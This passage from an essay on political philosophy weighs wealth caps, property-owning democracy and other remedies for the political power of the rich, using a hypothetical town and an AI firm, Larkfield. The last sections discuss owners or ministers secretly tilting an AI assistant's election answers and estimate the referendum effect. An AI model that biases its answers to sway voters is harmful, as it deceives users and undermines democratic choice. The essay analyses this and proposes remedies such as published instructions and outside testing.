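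Rawls has a simpler answer, because his guarantee allows people who care more about politics to have more influence. Raising money from many people is also harder than spending your own. Larkfield's founder could raise $50 million by spending 0.17 per cent of her $30 billion. If nobody could own more than $10 million, 500 people at the limit would each have to give 1 per cent of their wealth to raise the same sum. Somebody would have to persuade them all, which is much closer to how democratic politics is supposed to work.

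Robert Huseby, in a paper also called *The Limits of Limitarianism*, argues that Robeyns's theory is not really limitarian, because its limit on wealth is only a means to other goals. *The Expressive Injustice of Being Rich* calls this the redundancy objection. The objection is a reason to doubt that limitarianism is a separate principle of justice, but a government that wants political equality can still use such a limit. It then needs evidence that the limit would work better than the alternatives.

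### Could a cap make political power more worth buying?

Freiman points out that people need both the means and a motive to capture political power for private gain. Taxes on the rich reduce their means but increase their motive. He compares this to a bar where customers tip the bartender in return for free drinks. Nobody would tip $7 to get a $5 drink free, but if the owner raises the price to $10, the tip becomes worth paying. Similarly, a man who faces a $1 million tax bill will not spend $1.5 million to escape it, but he might if the bill doubled. Freiman also expects high taxes to make business less rewarding relative to politics, so some ambitious people may turn to seeking political favours.

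He contrasts such taxes with a pollution tax, which falls on the people who cause the harm. A tax on large fortunes falls equally on a billionaire who bribes senators and one who stays out of politics.

The size of the motive depends on how much money the owner has left to protect. An annual tax of 5 per cent on a $1 billion fortune costs her $50 million in the first year, so she has a strong reason to fight it. If a cap had reduced her fortune to $10 million, the same tax would cost her $500,000. A successful cap therefore eventually reduces the motive as well as the means, and Freiman's argument applies mainly to the transition. He would reply that nobody can assume the cap will succeed, because the rich may defeat it while they still have the money. He does not claim that they will, and leaves the question to social scientists.

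Freiman also argues that Rawls cannot reject welfare-state capitalism on the grounds he gives. Rawls was describing an ideal society whose members follow the principles of justice, and Freiman says the rich in such a society would not use their money to capture politics, so there would be no need to limit it. But the rich can gain unequal influence without knowingly cheating. A rich person who sincerely believes that low taxes help everyone may give money to candidates who agree. Timmer cites research showing that people's views on redistribution tend to favour themselves, so a rich person could easily hold this belief mistakenly.

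Some people conclude that governments should have less power. Freiman does not say this, but *Making Power Explicit* (Claassen and Herzog, 2021) quotes the economist Randall Holcombe, who writes that if elites abuse government power, "the obvious remedy is to reduce the power of government". Nobody would pay a lobbyist to obtain a subsidy that the government had no power to grant.

Limiting the government's power works well for subsidies, import barriers and tax exemptions, but badly when a firm wants the government to do nothing. Larkfield lobbied against a large fine for breaking safety rules, and a government with no power to fine AI firms would give Larkfield everything it wanted without Larkfield having to lobby.

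Claassen and Herzog describe a second response, which is to strengthen democratic control over government instead of shrinking government. They think the choice depends less on basic principles than on estimates of which institutions will last, and they accept that a country could combine the two. For example, it could keep a high tax on profits but abolish every exemption. A company that wanted to pay less tax would then have to campaign for a lower rate for all firms, including those that had paid nothing towards the campaign, so it would have less reason to fund one.

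### Is wealth already power?

All the answers so far treat political power as something the rich may or may not acquire. Lovett would object even to Birch's large fortunes, and his argument in *Wealth, Power, and Equality* rests on two premises.

Lovett's first premise is that unequal power makes a relationship unequal, as between a king and a subject. The inequality does not depend on contempt. A kidnapper whose victims openly despise him is still above them, because he can shoot them. Lovett thinks people have a claim not to be in such relationships, much as they have a claim not to be hit.

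His second premise is that unequal wealth gives unequal power. If power means the ability to change what people do, Elon Musk has power over you because he could pay you to be his bodyguard for a day. If it means the ability to change how well people's lives go, Bill Gates has power over you because he could make you rich. On either definition, a wealthier person has more power over you than you have over them.

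Lovett concludes that practically every inequality of wealth is objectionable and that only complete equality would fully remove the objection. He thinks an inequality is objectionable even if the poorer person was lazy or everybody benefits from it, because even a dictator who governs well subordinates people. He would accept a tax that reduced the fortunes of the rich without giving anyone else more money, because it would make other people less subordinate.

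He makes exceptions for parents, whose children cannot yet reason well, and for power that people have consented to, such as a teacher's. But he says nobody asked the rest of us whether Jeff Bezos should have a $150 billion fortune.

The second premise is more doubtful. Musk's offer gives him little power over someone with savings and a good job, who can refuse. The doctor in the case Lovett relies on has power over you because he has the only cure and you would die without it. In the introduction to the Fairness Foundation's *Why wealth matters*, the political theorist Stuart White puts more weight on dependence. People without wealth depend on employers, landlords, creditors, spouses or officials, who may then dominate them. If dependence is the problem, people need enough savings and good enough alternatives to say no, and a society could provide these without making everyone equally rich.

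Lovett is too confident that bans on donations and limits on lobbying would largely break the link between wealth and political influence. Elkjær and Klitgaard's results suggest that donations are not the main reason why policy favours the better-off, though they provide little evidence about billionaires. Lovett's two measures also would not stop a rich person from buying a television network, threatening to move a factory abroad or biasing an AI assistant's answers.

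Lovett's second premise makes his claim about politics harder to defend. If the rich can pay people to do almost anything, they can pay them to write pamphlets, run research institutes and organise voters. A rich resident of Birch could hire the town's forty best organisers at double their usual pay without donating to any candidate. Birch could ban this too, but it would have to decide which jobs counted as political. Lovett says that a complete ban on exchanging money for services would amount to expropriation. Because money is hard to separate from politics, he has a further reason to reduce inequality of wealth, though not to eliminate it.

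### When investors need not ask

Claassen and Herzog criticise theorists of justice for assuming the "primacy of politics", the idea that governments can always set the rules of the economy and enforce them against powerful firms. They suggest this assumption comes from the decades after the Second World War, when it was closer to the truth. In their model, political and economic power affect each other. A government may keep firms from becoming strong enough to dominate it, or a few people may use wealth to gain political power and political power to gain more wealth, which Claassen and Herzog call a "feudal cycle". Insulation is vulnerable to this cycle because a government has to maintain the barrier between wealth and politics.

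A government may also defer to investors who have paid nobody. Suppose a finance minister wants to raise the tax on profits from 20 to 30 per cent. She expects investors to build their next factories elsewhere and voters to blame her for the lost jobs, so she drops the plan before any investor has heard of it.

Claassen and Herzog report a dispute about how to describe such cases. Brian Barry argued that capitalists have power over democratic governments because they can block decisions and politicians anticipate this. Keith Dowding replied that capitalists are often just lucky, since they get what they want without trying. If Dowding is right, nobody has converted wealth into power, so Walzer's rule doesn't apply, even though voters who wanted the tax still don't get it.

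The financial crisis of 2008 showed how much such dependence can matter. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke, whom Claassen and Herzog cite, compared the bank rescues in Britain and the United States and found that the banks' position in each economy explained the outcomes better than deliberate attempts to influence politicians. HSBC earned most of its revenue outside Britain, so it could refuse to join the British government's plan, while the large American banks relied on the American market and could not defy their regulators. Governments therefore have some power over firms that depend on their domestic markets. Other research that Claassen and Herzog cite finds that banks in Canada and Australia had not taken the extreme risks that British and American banks took. It also finds that some banks had earlier worked to become too big for a government to let them fail, so a position that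 looks like luck may sometimes result from past effort.

Dispersing ownership would only partly solve this problem. If a million pension savers owned the factories, no single owner could threaten the finance minister, but fund managers would still look for the best returns, and she would still worry about losing investment. Other remedies are more direct. If neighbouring countries agreed on a minimum tax, investors would have fewer places to move their money for lower taxes. Public ownership of the largest firms would also keep much of the investment at home, but it would give officials more economic power.

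### If AI moves income from labour to capital

If AI does more of the work, a larger share of income may go to the owners of machines, software, shares and land. Suppose that in Birch $60 of every $100 of income now comes from wages and $40 from capital, and that the richest hundred residents earn 5 per cent of the wages. AI then changes the split to $30 from wages and $70 from capital. The effect on the richest hundred depends on how much of the capital they own.

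| Ownership of capital in Birch | Richest hundred's share of capital | Their share of income before AI | Their share of income after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 50% | 23% | 36.5% |
| Spread widely among residents | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Public, with equal dividends | 1% | 3.4% | 2.2% |

Insulation would still work after this change, though less well. A cap on gifts set at the price of a restaurant meal works however rich the donor becomes. But the richest hundred would find it easier to hire organisers, threaten to leave or challenge the rules in court.

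Property-owning democracy would do much better, as long as Birch spread ownership before the change, while the other residents still had the political strength to do it. But part of Rawls's version would lose value, because he wanted to spread education and skills as well as property, and skills may earn little if machines do most of the work.

Public ownership would keep incomes even more equal, but it would increase the danger that a state which no longer needs its citizens' work will stop listening to them. A government that owned the machines would be in a similar position to one that owns oil wells. Edmundson's solution would then depend heavily on free elections, which fair value is supposed to protect.

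A cap on fortunes would become more useful, because fortunes would grow faster. If machines could perform surgery, the incentive objection would depend less on surgeons retiring early and more on investors moving their money abroad.

Freiman's warning would become more serious. A government that could no longer raise much by taxing wages would have to tax capital heavily, so the owners of capital would have more to gain by capturing the government. Holcombe's remedy would work less well, because people who could no longer earn a living would need a state strong enough to share out the income from capital. Lovett's view would become more plausible, since people without wages or savings could not easily refuse a rich person's offer. But a guaranteed income or an equal share of the town's capital would restore much of their ability to refuse without making everyone equally rich.

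### If the influence comes from capability

A cap on fortunes would not affect the salaried engineer who sets an AI assistant's instructions, and it might not end the founder's control either. The founder could sell most of her shares to get below $10 million but keep a special class of shares with extra votes, which would still let her decide how the assistant answers questions about an election.

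Property-owning democracy has the same weakness, because a few managers would still run the assistant no matter how many people owned Larkfield. Public ownership would give ministers control, but those who want to be re-elected might be even more tempted than Larkfield's managers to bias the answers.

Limits on political money could even make the problem worse. Freiman notes that if the total amount of political influence is fixed, reducing the influence of money may just shift influence to people who are good-looking or charismatic. The owner of an assistant could benefit in the same way. If Birch limited every campaign to $10,000 and Larkfield's assistant talked to half the voters, no candidate could afford enough advertising to answer it.

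Lovett's first premise applies directly to capability, since he counts the power to persuade as power over people. But his remedy would not work, because a firm could still bias its assistant even in a country where wealth was completely equal.

Walzer's form of insulation adapts best, because it forbids the improper use of any good, including expertise. A government would need rules about what people do with AI systems as well as what they do with money. It could require Larkfield to publish the assistant's instructions and let outsiders test its answers. Holcombe's idea of leaving less to capture also has a useful counterpart, since a ministry that can pay pensions without Larkfield's systems has less to fear if the firm threatens to withdraw them.

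Dispersal can also work if a country disperses control of the systems instead of the money they earn. When 40 per cent of voters used Larkfield's assistant, secretly tilting its answers gained the firm about 0.6 percentage points in a referendum. If four independent firms each served 10 per cent of voters, the same tilt by one of them would gain about 0.15 points. But if all four opposed the same AI law and tilted their answers the same way, they would together gain about 0.6 points, even if they had never discussed it.
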